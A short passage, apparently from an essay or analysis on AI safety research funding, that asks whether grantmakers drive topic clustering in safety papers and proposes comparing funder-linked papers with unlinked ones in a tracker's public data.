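Funders are unlikely to be the main reason safety papers cluster on a few topics, since most of the papers have no known link to them. Grantmakers may still have influenced those papers indirectly by making certain topics fashionable. A first test would be to use the Tracker's public data to compare the topics of the 600 linked papers with those of the other 1,700. If the linked papers are more concentrated on a few topics, the critics of grantmakers have a stronger case. If they are more varied, the dedicated funders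 may be doing more to spread researchers across topics than to concentrate them.
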